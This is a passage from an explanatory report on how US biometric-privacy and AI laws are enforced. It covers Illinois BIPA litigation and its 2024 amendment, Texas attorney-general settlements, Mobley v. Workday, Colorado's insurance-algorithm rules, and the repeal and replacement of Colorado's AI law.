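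Two weeks later the court decided *Cothron*. Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant, where employees scanned a finger to open their pay stubs and work computers. She alleged that the company had not asked for her consent until 2018. White Castle argued that any claim arose with her first scan after the act took effect in 2008, so she had sued years too late. The court held, by four votes to three, that a new claim arose with every scan and every transmission of a scan to the outside company that checked it.

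The act sets damages "for each violation", so the ruling suggested that a company might owe $1,000 per scan. An employee who uses a time clock at the start and end of each shift and of each lunch break scans four times a day. Over 250 working days a year and five years, that makes

4 × 250 × 5 = 5,000 scans, or 5,000 × $1,000 = $5 million

for one worker, and $25 million if the employer was reckless. If the law counted each person once, the worker would get $1,000 or $5,000.

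White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to 9,500 current and former employees. The Illinois Supreme Court replied that judges could award less, because the act says only that a winner "may" recover damages. The court also found nothing in the act to suggest that legislators intended to destroy businesses. But it did not explain how a judge should choose a lower amount, and it asked the legislature to clarify the law.

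Justice David Overstreet's dissent raised two strong objections. A company that deliberately sold someone's fingerprint to a stranger might owe $5,000, while an employer that carelessly collected fingerprints through a time clock could owe hundreds or thousands of times as much. And a worker who knew about the violation would gain by waiting to sue, since each day's scans added to the claim. The majority shared a federal appeals court's worry that if only the first scan counted, a company that had missed its chance to get consent would have little reason to start asking. Overstreet thought that court orders and the risk of new claims from each new employee would be reason enough.

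### One award per person

The legislature responded in August 2024 with an amendment that limits each person to one award for repeated scans by the same method. The same limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature counts as a written release.

Suppose an employer has 100 workers on a fingerprint time clock, replaces 50 of them every year and has never asked for consent. The rules on time limits and counting produce very different totals:

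| Rule | What counts | Damages at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Only a person's first scan gives a claim; one-year limit | 50 people hired in the past year | $50,000 |
| Only a person's first scan gives a claim; five-year limit | 250 people hired in the past five years | $250,000 |
| Every scan gives a claim and a separate award; five-year limit | 500,000 scans | $500 million |
| Every scan gives a claim, but each person gets one award; five-year limit | 350 people who used the clock in the past five years | $350,000 |

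The last row shows the law since 2024, as federal courts now read it. It largely addresses both sides' concerns in *Cothron*. Workers gain nothing by waiting to sue, because further scans don't increase the award, and an employer that never asked for consent can't escape liability by pointing out that the first scan was long ago.

The remaining penalty can still deter violations. If notices and releases cost this employer $10 per worker (an invented figure), it saves $3,500 by ignoring the law for five years and risks $350,000. Breaking the law saves money on average only if the chance of a successful suit is below 1%. The comparable threshold for an employer that skipped a $50,000 audit under New York's Local Law 144 was about 9%.

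The amendment did not specify whether it applied to pending suits. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that Union Pacific had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 per scan, he could have claimed $7.5 million, but only $5,000 under the new rule. At the hearing in February 2026, one judge said it seemed that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change", according to Law360's *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*.

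The label mattered because Illinois courts apply procedural changes, including changes in remedies, to pending cases, but apply substantive changes only to later conduct. On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, held in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* that the amendment changed only the remedy. The legislature had put it in the section on damages and left companies' duties unchanged. The trial courts in all three cases before the panel had ruled the other way.

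The Illinois Supreme Court may still disagree, since the federal judges were only predicting how it would rule on a question of state law. Duffy, Ortiz and Moore (2026), who represent employers, warn of this in *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling*. They also note that smaller claims may no longer qualify for federal court, where an individual suit of this kind generally needs more than $75,000 at stake and a class action more than $5 million. At $1,000 per person, a class would need more than 5,000 members. Defendants who won the lower cap in federal court could therefore end up in state courts, which do not have to follow *Clay*.

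Duffy and colleagues point out that the cap doesn't expressly limit awards for failing to publish a destruction policy, profiting from the data or protecting it badly. A worker whose employer collected her fingerprint, sent it to a vendor and had no destruction policy might still claim three awards. Class actions also continue. In one of the three cases decided with *Clay*, a judge later let a former employee of Universal Intermodal Services sue on behalf of a class, even though some members might have signed consent forms, according to Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row*.

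### What the lawsuits paid

Companies have settled for far less than the theoretical maximum.

| Defendant | Theoretical damages | Settlement | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $6.9 billion for 6.9 million users at $1,000 each | $650 million | At least $345 for each person who claimed |
| BNSF Railway | $228 million, the jury's award | $75 million | About $1,640 per driver, before fees |
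| White Castle | More than $17 billion, by its own estimate | About $9.4 million | Just under $1,000 per worker, before fees |

The Facebook case, which began in 2015, concerned software that suggested names for faces in photographs. The plaintiffs said the company had made digital templates of their faces without written consent. Facebook first offered $550 million, but Judge James Donato questioned whether that was enough, and he approved a larger settlement in February 2021. About 1.6 million people filed claims, a little over a fifth of the class. The median claim rate was 9% in the consumer class actions that the Federal Trade Commission studied for a 2019 report.

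Donato awarded the lawyers $97.5 million, or 15% of the fund. Claimants did well partly because most eligible people never filed a claim. If all 6.9 million had filed, each would have received about $80.

BNSF was the first company to take a BIPA class action to a jury. Truck drivers had scanned their fingerprints at the gates of its rail yards. In October 2022 the jury found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, one for each driver, and the judge awarded $5,000 for each, or $228 million in total. After *Cothron*, the drivers' lawyers pressed for a larger award. They had already argued that the evidence showed 136,800 violations, which would have meant $684 million. But *Cothron* had also described damages as discretionary, so the judge set the award aside and ordered a new trial on the amount. The parties settled before that trial.

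White Castle's settlement was less than 0.1% of the company's own worst-case estimate, but the threat of per-scan damages may still have influenced the amount. Mondaq's *BIPA amendment precluding per scan recovery held retroactive*, an article sympathetic to defendants, criticizes plaintiffs' lawyers for using the prospect of "annihilative damages" to inflate their demands. White Castle, though, settled for close to a single $1,000 award per worker, roughly what the amended act now provides for a negligent violation.

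Lawyers expect *Clay* to reduce settlements further, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026). Two time-clock settlements from the autumn of 2026 show no obvious collapse in amounts. Aljets (2026) reported in *ITS Technologies & Logistics settles biometric privacy class action for $925,000* that workers at a logistics company could claim about $964 each from a $925,000 fund. Levine (2026) wrote in *ZK Technology BIPA Settlement* that airport ground workers would probably receive $800 to $2,000 each from a $635,160 fund. Two cases can't establish a trend, and the parties may have agreed on the amounts before the ruling.

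Very large claims also remain possible, because the amendment limits the number of awards each person can receive but not how many people can sue. In June 2026 a federal judge allowed a class action over face scans in Apple's Photos app to advance (Bilyk, 2026, *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans*). The case could be worth up to $32.5 billion (Young, 2026, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*). That equals $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people. The Seventh Circuit declined to hear Apple's appeal against the decision to let the plaintiffs sue as a class.

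Samsung defeated a similar suit at an early stage. The appeals court found that phone and tablet users had not plausibly alleged that the company had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. People know when they put a finger on a time clock, but a right to sue may be of little use when they can't tell whether a face scan stays on their phone or goes to the manufacturer, as may be the case here.

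### Clearview AI and the equity stake

Clearview AI copied billions of photos from the internet and built a search engine for faces, which it sold mainly to police. Most of the people in its database had never dealt with the company. BIPA suits against it led to two very different settlements.

The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued Clearview in an Illinois court, and in a 2022 settlement the company accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private companies and individuals access to its database. It also agreed not to sell access to Illinois state and local agencies, including the police, for five years. BIPA would not have let anyone sue those agencies, but it gave the groups enough bargaining power over Clearview to restrict its sales to the agencies.

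Clearview did not have the money sought in separate federal class actions, so the lawyers negotiated a 23% stake in the company's value, worth about $52 million at a valuation of $225 million. Class members would have received cash only after an event such as a sale of the company or a stock market listing, or if a court-appointed official demanded a share of its revenue. A federal judge approved the deal in March 2025 over the objections of more than 20 attorneys general. One problem was that people who objected to Clearview's business would have profited from its growth.

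In July 2026, after six years of litigation, an appeals panel threw out the settlement, leaving the class with no money. According to Bilyk (2026), in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*, the judges said the lawyers had not represented everyone involved and had designed the settlement largely to preserve their own chance of a big payout.

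### What companies changed

The clearest changes are the ones that settlements required, such as Clearview's 2022 restrictions. Facebook also had to turn its face recognition setting off by default for class members, and delete their templates unless they consented.

Some companies withdrew products from Illinois and cited the law as their reason. Sony did not sell Aibo, its robot dog, in the state because the robot recognises its owner's face. Sony's customer support page cited BIPA, and no court had ordered the company to act. It is unclear whether Illinois residents benefited. BIPA would have allowed Sony to sell the dog with a notice and a release, but the company evidently preferred to lose the sales.

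Other changes are harder to attribute to the lawsuit. In November 2021, nine months after the $650 million settlement, Facebook announced that it would shut down face recognition in photos and delete more than a billion templates worldwide. It cited public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. The settlement probably contributed, but the company was also under heavy criticism for other reasons that autumn, and it went much further than Illinois law required.

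White Castle began asking employees for consent in 2018, according to Cothron's complaint. Workers had already started suing other employers over fingerprint scans, so fear of a suit is a plausible reason for the change, but the court record contains no explanation. It is also unclear whether fear of lawsuits has changed employers' practices in general. Law firms now advise employers to collect signed releases, check that vendors delete old data, and offer an alternative to the fingerprint clock. Counting releases from before and after *Rosenbach* would show how many employers followed that advice, but employers keep the releases in their own files.

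### Are private suits a good way to enforce the law?

Business groups told the court in *Cothron* that none of the 1,700 plaintiffs had alleged a data breach or identity theft. This is a serious objection to a law that can cost a company millions, but the lack of allegations doesn't show that no harm occurred. Since *Rosenbach*, plaintiffs have not needed to allege such harm, and a victim of identity theft may be unable to trace it to a particular time clock. Even if breaches were rare, that could be because the law's rules on storage and deletion were working.

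Critics also object to who gets sued. Many suits are against employers that used an ordinary time clock to record hours and had no plan to exploit anyone's fingerprints. Overstreet described an employer that obtained consent from 95 of 100 workers and let the other five use the clock for a week before they signed. If damages were counted for every scan, the employer could owe $100,000. The 2024 amendment cuts that to $5,000, which removes most of the unfairness in his example.

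An earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5374*, would have gone further by exempting employers whose union contracts set their own rules on biometric data. The legislature did not adopt that exemption, but in March 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court gave many of these employers similar protection by holding that federal labour law displaces BIPA claims that depend on interpreting certain union contracts.

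The complaint about lawyers has more force since the amendment. Lawyers look for large groups of identifiable people and a defendant that can pay. Time clock cases are ideal because the employer's records list everyone who used the clock. A small company that secretly sold a few dozen voiceprints would harm each person more, but lawyers would be much less interested in suing it. The Clearview settlement shows another risk, that lawyers will accept terms that suit them better than the class. Judges caught that problem only on appeal.

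Defenders of private suits reply that no public body would have brought most of these cases. BIPA didn't make any public body responsible for enforcing it, so the argument depends on what would have happened if Illinois had left enforcement to the attorney general, as Texas and Washington do with their biometric laws. As a rough comparison, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has about 40 enforcement lawyers for all its laws, so 1,700 biometric cases would have meant more than 40 for each lawyer. An agency could have won cheaper and broader results by choosing a few important cases, and might well have chosen Facebook and Clearview, but it is hard to believe that it would have pursued hundreds of cases over time clocks.

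Whether private suits were a good way to enforce the law depends on how much the time-clock cases matter. The legislature wanted every company to ask before it took a fingerprint, including small ones that no agency would ever visit. The suits gave those companies a reason to comply. The cost to companies was disproportionate between *Cothron* and the amendment, but it is easier to defend now that each worker can recover only one award.

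### A route for people harmed by AI at work

BIPA regulates data collection, so it can't help an applicant when software unfairly rejects her résumé. Another Illinois law, House Bill 3773, has given her a way to complain since January 1, 2026. The law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in August 2024, added AI to the state's Human Rights Act. An employer violates the act if its use of AI has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. The applicant does not have to show that anyone intended to discriminate. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic, and they must notify employees when they use AI for such decisions.

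In 2025, the federal government began to turn against claims based on unequal outcomes. Illinois applicants can still bring these claims under state law, which has made the word "effect" more important.

She can't go straight to court as she could under BIPA. She must first file a charge with the Illinois Department of Human Rights, normally within two years. She can then let the department investigate, or opt out and sue. If the department has not finished within a year, she can take the case to court or to the state's Human Rights Commission. Someone who filed in January 2026 and waited the full year could not sue before 2027.

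The remedies also differ. An applicant who wins a discrimination suit can recover her actual losses and legal fees, and may get the job, but the law sets no fixed sum per person. Suppose biased software lowers women's chances of getting a $50,000 job from 5% to 4%. The average loss is 1% of a year's pay, or $500 per applicant, but no one woman can easily prove that she would have been hired. BIPA would give her $1,000 for an unauthorised face scan without requiring her to prove any loss.

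Evidence is harder to get. HB 3773 does not require employers to audit for bias or publish results, so an applicant starts without the figures that Local Law 144 is supposed to make public. Its notice requirement refers to employees, so an outside applicant may never learn that software scored her. If she does get to court, her lawyers can demand the employer's records of who applied and whom the software selected, and calculate the impact ratios themselves. If the software scanned her face during a video interview without a written release, she may also have a BIPA claim, which would probably be easier to win.

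## Enforcement by attorneys general, licensing regulators and older laws

Texas and Washington also regulate biometric data, but originally only their attorneys general could enforce the laws. Comparing them with Illinois gives a rough idea of what changes when the people affected can't sue.

### Three biometric laws

| | Illinois | Texas | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2008 | 2009 | 2017 |
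| Who can sue under it | Anyone affected | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Sum at stake | $1,000 or $5,000 in damages | Civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation | Penalties under the state's Consumer Protection Act |
| Record | More than 1,700 suits from 2019 to mid-2023 | First suit in February 2022 | No settlement on the scale of those in Texas |

The Texas law forbids companies to capture a fingerprint or face scan for a commercial purpose without first informing the person and getting consent. In February 2022, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in what he described as the first lawsuit under the act. Hunton's *Meta Settles Texas Biometric Data Lawsuit for Record $1.4 Billion* dates the law to 2009, while JURIST's *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas* (2024) gives 2001. Even on the later date, companies could ignore the law for at least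 12 years without being sued. Facebook launched its face-tagging feature in 2011 and ran it for most of that time.

Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years, and admitted no wrongdoing. Google agreed in May 2025 to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle two lawsuits that covered location tracking and browsing in Chrome's "Incognito" mode as well as biometric data. The total therefore doesn't show how much Google paid for the biometric claims alone. The location claims relied on the state's general law against deceptive business practices, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Google to pay Texas $1.4B to end privacy cases* (2025) reported that Google had won lower-court rulings in both cases earlier that year.

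Meta's settlements are easier to compare because the Illinois and Texas cases concerned the same feature. The company paid about $48 per resident in Texas and $51 in Illinois, based on 2020 census figures, so the Texas attorney general recovered about as much per resident as private lawyers did in Illinois. Illinois users who filed a claim got at least $345 each, while Paxton's office did not say whether Texas's money would go into the state's general fund, according to The Texas Tribune (2024).

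Texas also had the advantage of suing second. A judge had approved the Illinois settlement a year before Paxton sued, so both sides knew Meta had already paid $650 million over similar claims. Facebook had announced three months before the Texas suit that it would shut the feature down, so the suit can't have caused the shutdown. Nobody knows whether Texas would have sued, or recovered as much, if Illinois residents had not sued first.

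The states differed more in how they treated small companies. Hundreds of Illinois employers faced suits over fingerprint time clocks, while Texas's two big cases were against two of the richest companies in the world. A Texas warehouse with the same clock risked a larger penalty per violation but had almost no chance of being sued. Part of this difference may come from what the laws require. Illinois requires a signed release, so a missing form proves a violation, but Texas requires only notice and consent, which an employer may be able to show in other ways.

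Washington's 2017 law is narrower still. It excludes data generated from photographs, so it would have been a poor basis for a case about Facebook's photo tags. Washington later gave individuals a way to sue over biometric data as well, through the My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023. They can bring claims under the state's Consumer Protection Act if they can show an injury to their business or property. That is harder than in Illinois, where losing control of the data counts as an injury.

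### Cases without an AI law

Attorneys general can also bring AI cases under laws that don't mention AI. Nearly every state bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and these bans cover false claims about software just as they cover false claims about other products. Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell issued an advisory to this effect in April 2024.

In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit. A hallucination is a false or misleading output. Attorney General Ken Paxton called the figures "likely inaccurate". The state used its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, and the central evidence was the company's website (Troutman, 2024).

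Confirming a claim this precise takes a lot of work. If the rate applies to each summary, a reviewer would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000. Disproving it takes much less work, because if the claim were true, a random sample of 1,000 summaries would have only about a 1% chance of containing a severe error.

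The settlement did not determine whether the claim was true. Pieces paid nothing, but it had to either explain clearly what its metrics meant or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The company denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. The agreement lasts five years, but the state can end it after one.

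Massachusetts looked further into a company's internal workings. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million over its use of algorithms to decide who got a loan and at what interest rate. The state relied on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its own Consumer Protection Act, which also let the attorney general's office investigate before filing anything in court. The settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, cites internal chats, written policies and details of how the company's models worked, none of which a rejected borrower could have seen.

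One of Earnest's models used the cohort default rate, the average rate at which former students of a given college default on their loans. An applicant could get a lower score because other people from the same college had defaulted. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, a separate rule automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card.

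Earnest also had to tell rejected applicants why it had turned them down. Staff chose the reasons from a drop-down menu that lacked some of the real ones, such as the ranking of the applicant's school, so they sometimes picked a wrong one. The company's policy required staff to certify in writing to the compliance officer that any new lending criterion was fair, but the officer never received a certification.

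Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. But the state treated the failure to test the models for unequal outcomes as part of an unfair practice in itself. If courts accept that theory, a consumer law that doesn't mention audits can require something close to one. The settlement explicitly requires Earnest to test its lending models every year, keep records of each decision for four years and give the state raw data on request. Earnest must also stop using the cohort default rate and school rankings. New York City's hiring law doesn't give the city comparable access to information about an employer's software.

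The investigation came late for some borrowers, because Earnest had stopped using the cohort default rate in that model in September 2017, nearly eight years before the settlement. The state may use the $2.5 million to pay consumers, but it doesn't have to.

### Mobley v. Workday

Private plaintiffs can use older laws too, but they have to sue before they can demand a company's records. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, under federal laws against discrimination based on race, age and disability.

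These laws mainly regulate employers, so the first dispute was whether they cover a software vendor. In July 2024 the court held that Workday could be liable as its customers' "agent" if they had delegated some of their applicant screening to it, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). The older laws can therefore reach vendors, on whom Local Law 144 places no duty. The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but let Mobley argue that its software had a discriminatory effect.

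In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which each person must choose to join. Workday argued that it did not recommend candidates. Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) cited Workday's website, which advertised AI-driven "job recommendations". It also cited the company's written answers, which said that its Candidate Skills Match feature rated applicants' fit for a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Mobley needed only plausible allegations at that stage, so the order did not decide whether the ratings were biased.

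Proving bias has gone slowly. In January 2026 Lin criticised Mobley's lawyers in an *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026). The lawyers had received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any of them, and they were still waiting for Workday's bias audit data. Lin wrote that evidence submitted by Workday suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel".

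Workday also argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over unequal effects. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, according to HR Dive, but neither covers California, and the age claim is still pending. In June 2026 Lin ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law from applicants outside the state, because it allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. She allowed a claim that the software treats gaps in a person's work history as a sign of disability, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Workday says its technology looks only at qualifications.

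The plaintiffs asked in September to sue on behalf of nationwide classes. On November 10 Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argued that:

- for most of these people, nothing shows that its AI ever scored them;
- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contains no ages;
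- applicants described the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument suggests a useful test. If the software disadvantages older applicants, the gap between older and younger applicants' success rates should be wider at the 112 employers than at the others. Neither personal accounts of rejection nor the data without applicants' ages can show whether it is.

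A long run of rejections is weak evidence too. Employers using Workday made about 27 million offers on 356 million applications in 2024, according to testimony that the plaintiffs cite in Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had an independent 7.6% chance, someone who applied 100 times would fail every time with a probability of

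(1 − 0.076)^100 ≈ 0.0004,

or about 1 in 2,700. That looks suspicious for one person, but with so many people applying, some would have such a run by luck. Real chances also vary with the job and the applicant.

Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

### Insurers and the power over a licence

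Insurers need a state licence to sell policies, so the state regulator knows which companies operate there and can demand reports from all of them. Colorado used this advantage in SB 21-169, a 2021 law that prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, such as credit scores or purchasing habits, in ways that unfairly discriminate. The law also covers algorithms that use such data.

The state's Division of Insurance began with life insurers. Since November 2023, they have needed a documented system for governing these data and models. Each had to report its progress by June 2024 and attest to full compliance that December and every year afterwards, according to JD Supra. An insurer that can't attest must file a plan to correct the problem, and one that uses no covered data or models must confirm that in a report, according to BABL AI's *Colorado Commissioner Approves Regulation 10-1-1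 for Insurers*.

That exemption report solves much of the problem of null compliance, in which a missing document may or may not be a violation. When a Colorado life insurer files nothing, the Division knows that the insurer still has to provide at least an explanation. An insurer could still claim an exemption falsely, but only by making a false statement to the regulator that licenses it.

In August 2025 the Division extended the rule to car and health insurers. They had to submit an interim report by December 1, 2025, and comply by July 1, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI-Related Governance and Risk Management Obligations* (2025).

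The rule does less to check the results that insurers' models produce. In September 2023 the Division circulated a draft that would have required life insurers to test their models quantitatively, and the following June the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, presented its own version, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). When the Division amended its governance rule in 2025, such testing was still only a possibility, according to Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025). An insurer could therefore have thorough documentation and still use a model that overcharges one racial group.

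Sanctions can include suspending or revoking a licence, according to *What is the Colorado AI Insurance Law?*, a guide from FairNow, which sells compliance software. There is no public sign that the Division has done either under this law, and no published count of how many insurers complied. The Division may have corrected problems privately, as regulators with regular access to companies often do, or it may have filed the reports without checking them.

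A regulator would also hesitate to close an insurer over a flawed model, because closure could hurt the policyholders the regulator is supposed to protect. The threat of losing a licence probably works best on smaller matters. An insurer that needs the Division's goodwill every year has a strong reason to answer its questions, even if it never expects to be closed.

### Should attorneys general have sole authority?

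Supporters of exclusive enforcement by attorneys general argue that one office can interpret a vague phrase such as "materially influences" consistently, while hundreds of private suits could produce conflicting rulings until a higher court settles the matter. An attorney general can also warn a company that made an honest mistake instead of suing it. This argument is serious because a private suit in Illinois exposed White Castle to a possible $17 billion in damages over fingerprint scans that had caused no known identity theft.

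Government lawyers are also better equipped to uncover hidden harms. Campbell's office obtained Earnest's internal chats without first persuading a judge that it had a plausible case, while Mobley's lawyers still have no data on applicants' ages. This is a good reason to give attorneys general investigative powers, but it doesn't justify barring others from suing. Massachusetts's settlement with Earnest expressly leaves private parties free to bring their own claims.

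The main objection to relying on attorneys general is that they may do nothing. Texas brought no case under its biometric law for more than a decade, and a Texan whose employer broke that law had no other way to enforce it. Part of the problem is a shortage of staff. Texas hired private law firms for both of its billion-dollar cases, including Norton Rose Fulbright (2025) for the one against Google. Outside lawyers can make up for a small staff when the defendant is rich, but they don't help much when a case is worth a few thousand dollars.

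Enforcement priorities also change with elections. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) supported Mobley in 2024 and cited its own guidance on hiring algorithms. It later deleted that guidance, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop relying on unequal effects as grounds for enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Even before that order, the EEOC had never brought its own suit over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Mobley's case survived the change because he had sued Workday himself. There would probably be no case if the EEOC alone had been able to sue.

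The strongest argument for letting only the attorney general enforce a law is that it restrains litigation, but a legislature can get much of that restraint by other means. Illinois kept private suits and limited each person to one award, which removed the most extreme claims. Exclusive enforcement makes more sense when a violation has no identifiable victim, such as failing to file a report with a regulator. It is harder to defend for hiring and lending, where a rejected applicant has lost something and the attorney general may be busy with other cases.

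Colorado's next attorney general will decide how vigorously to enforce SB 26-189. The law is due to apply in January 2027, the month Attorney General Phil Weiser reaches his term limit.

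## Delay, lawsuits and repeal before a law takes effect

Colorado enacted its first AI law, SB 24-205, in May 2024, postponed it, and repealed it in May 2026, less than seven weeks before it was due to take effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but a federal court order currently prevents the attorney general from enforcing it.

### How the first law ended

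Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 on May 17, 2024, but published his "reservations" at the same time. He worried that a patchwork of state rules would hamper innovation and deter competition. Four weeks later Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, said they wanted to revise it. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the lawsuit against the law, recounts this history at length, and such doubts from the officials responsible for a law are useful to a company that wants a judge to block it.

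Legislators did not agree on a revision in 2025. That May, Polis, Weiser, three members of Congress and Denver's mayor asked them to delay the law until January 2027. In August, Weiser described the law as "really problematic", and Polis called a special session. The legislature moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026 and left the duties unchanged. A delay was easier to pass than a revision because legislators could agree that the law wasn't ready without agreeing on how to fix it.

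On March 17, 2026, a state working group proposed a much narrower law built around transparency and notice, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*. Nobody had introduced a bill when xAI sued on April 9. The Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side two weeks later, and on April 27 a magistrate judge suspended enforcement with Weiser's agreement.

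Sponsors introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, and both chambers had passed it by May 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Polis signed it on May 14, 13 days after its introduction.

The lawsuit probably affected the timing of the repeal more than the content of the new law. The working group had published its proposal three weeks before xAI sued, and legislators already had to act before their session ended in mid-May or let the old law take effect in June. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine attributes the revision to both industry pressure and the suit.

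### The two laws compared

| Duty | SB 24-205 (repealed) | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care | No such duty, but other laws against discrimination still apply |
| Risk management | Deployers needed a policy and programme | None |
| Impact assessment | Deployers had to assess each system at least once a year | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Companies had to report discrimination they discovered | None |
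| Documentation for deployers | Included known risks of discrimination | Intended and harmful uses, types of training data, known limitations |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | The main reasons and the AI's contribution | The decision and the software's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of personal data | Required | Required, but not for opinions, predictions or scores |
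| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if "commercially reasonable" |

The new law removed the duties to look for bias across a whole system and kept most of people's rights in individual cases. It also defines human review more precisely. Under the text the Colorado General Assembly passed, the reviewer must be trained for the task, have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the relevant evidence and not simply default to the software's output.

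Suppose a lender's software rejects a woman because its records wrongly show a missed payment. Under SB 26-189, the lender has to tell her that software played a role, and she can correct the record and ask a person to reconsider, which could get her the loan.

The new law does much less about bias that doesn't come from a factual error. Suppose the software rejects 20 of every 100 creditworthy men and 30 of every 100 creditworthy women. Each rejected woman can ask for an explanation and a review, but no single case will reveal the ten extra rejections. Someone has to compare the groups, which the new law doesn't require. An impact assessment under the old law might have caught the problem, although a company could have done the assessment badly.

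### Retreat or repair

Morrison Foerster describes the new law as a "lighter-touch" regime that replaces comprehensive governance with disclosure. Companies had objected that the old law was complex and expensive, and a small deployer that bought one hiring tool would have struggled to do a good yearly assessment of a product it couldn't inspect. Supporters of the change can also point out that both chambers passed the bill by overwhelming majorities and that Rodriguez, who wrote the old law, sponsored the new one.

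The central duty in Colorado's old law required companies to guard against discriminatory outcomes. The new law also concerns outcomes, since a person's rights now depend on whether she suffered a bad one. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is therefore only partly right when it defends the new law for shifting attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

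The new law removes some duplication. Insurers subject to Colorado's insurance-algorithm law generally count as compliant when they sell or price insurance, and lenders can use the rejection notices that federal law already requires if they contain the necessary information. Holland & Knight (2026) call such protections absent or underdeveloped in the first law. Some exemptions do more than avoid duplication. Hospitals and other organisations covered by federal health privacy law are exempt from most of the duties, except in employment decisions, although health privacy rules do not require software to be tested for bias.

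The new law is stronger in one respect. It confirms that developers as well as deployers can be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, and it requires courts to divide the fault between them. Derek Mobley needed more than a year of litigation to establish that a similar claim against Workday could proceed under federal law. Colorado also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so a vendor can't use a standard contract to shift all of its liability to its customers.

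A rejected applicant could use the new notices to build such a case. If she asks, the deployer must give her the software's name, version and developer, as far as it has this information. She would still have to get data on other applicants and prove discrimination, at her own expense. The law therefore moves much of the work of finding bias from companies to the people they reject. This retreats from the aim of the 2024 law, though the new law may be easier for companies to follow and for the state to defend in court.

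### xAI's constitutional arguments

JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that the complaint makes six constitutional claims. The claims rest on four main arguments, none of which is that a federal AI statute overrides Colorado's law.

xAI's main argument concerns free speech. SB 24-205 prohibited algorithmic discrimination but made an exception for efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. xAI argued that the state was therefore forcing it to change the answers of its chatbot, Grok, to fit Colorado's views on race. This overstates what the exception did, because it permitted such efforts and did not require them. The law was also concerned with decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, not with whatever Grok might say in conversation.

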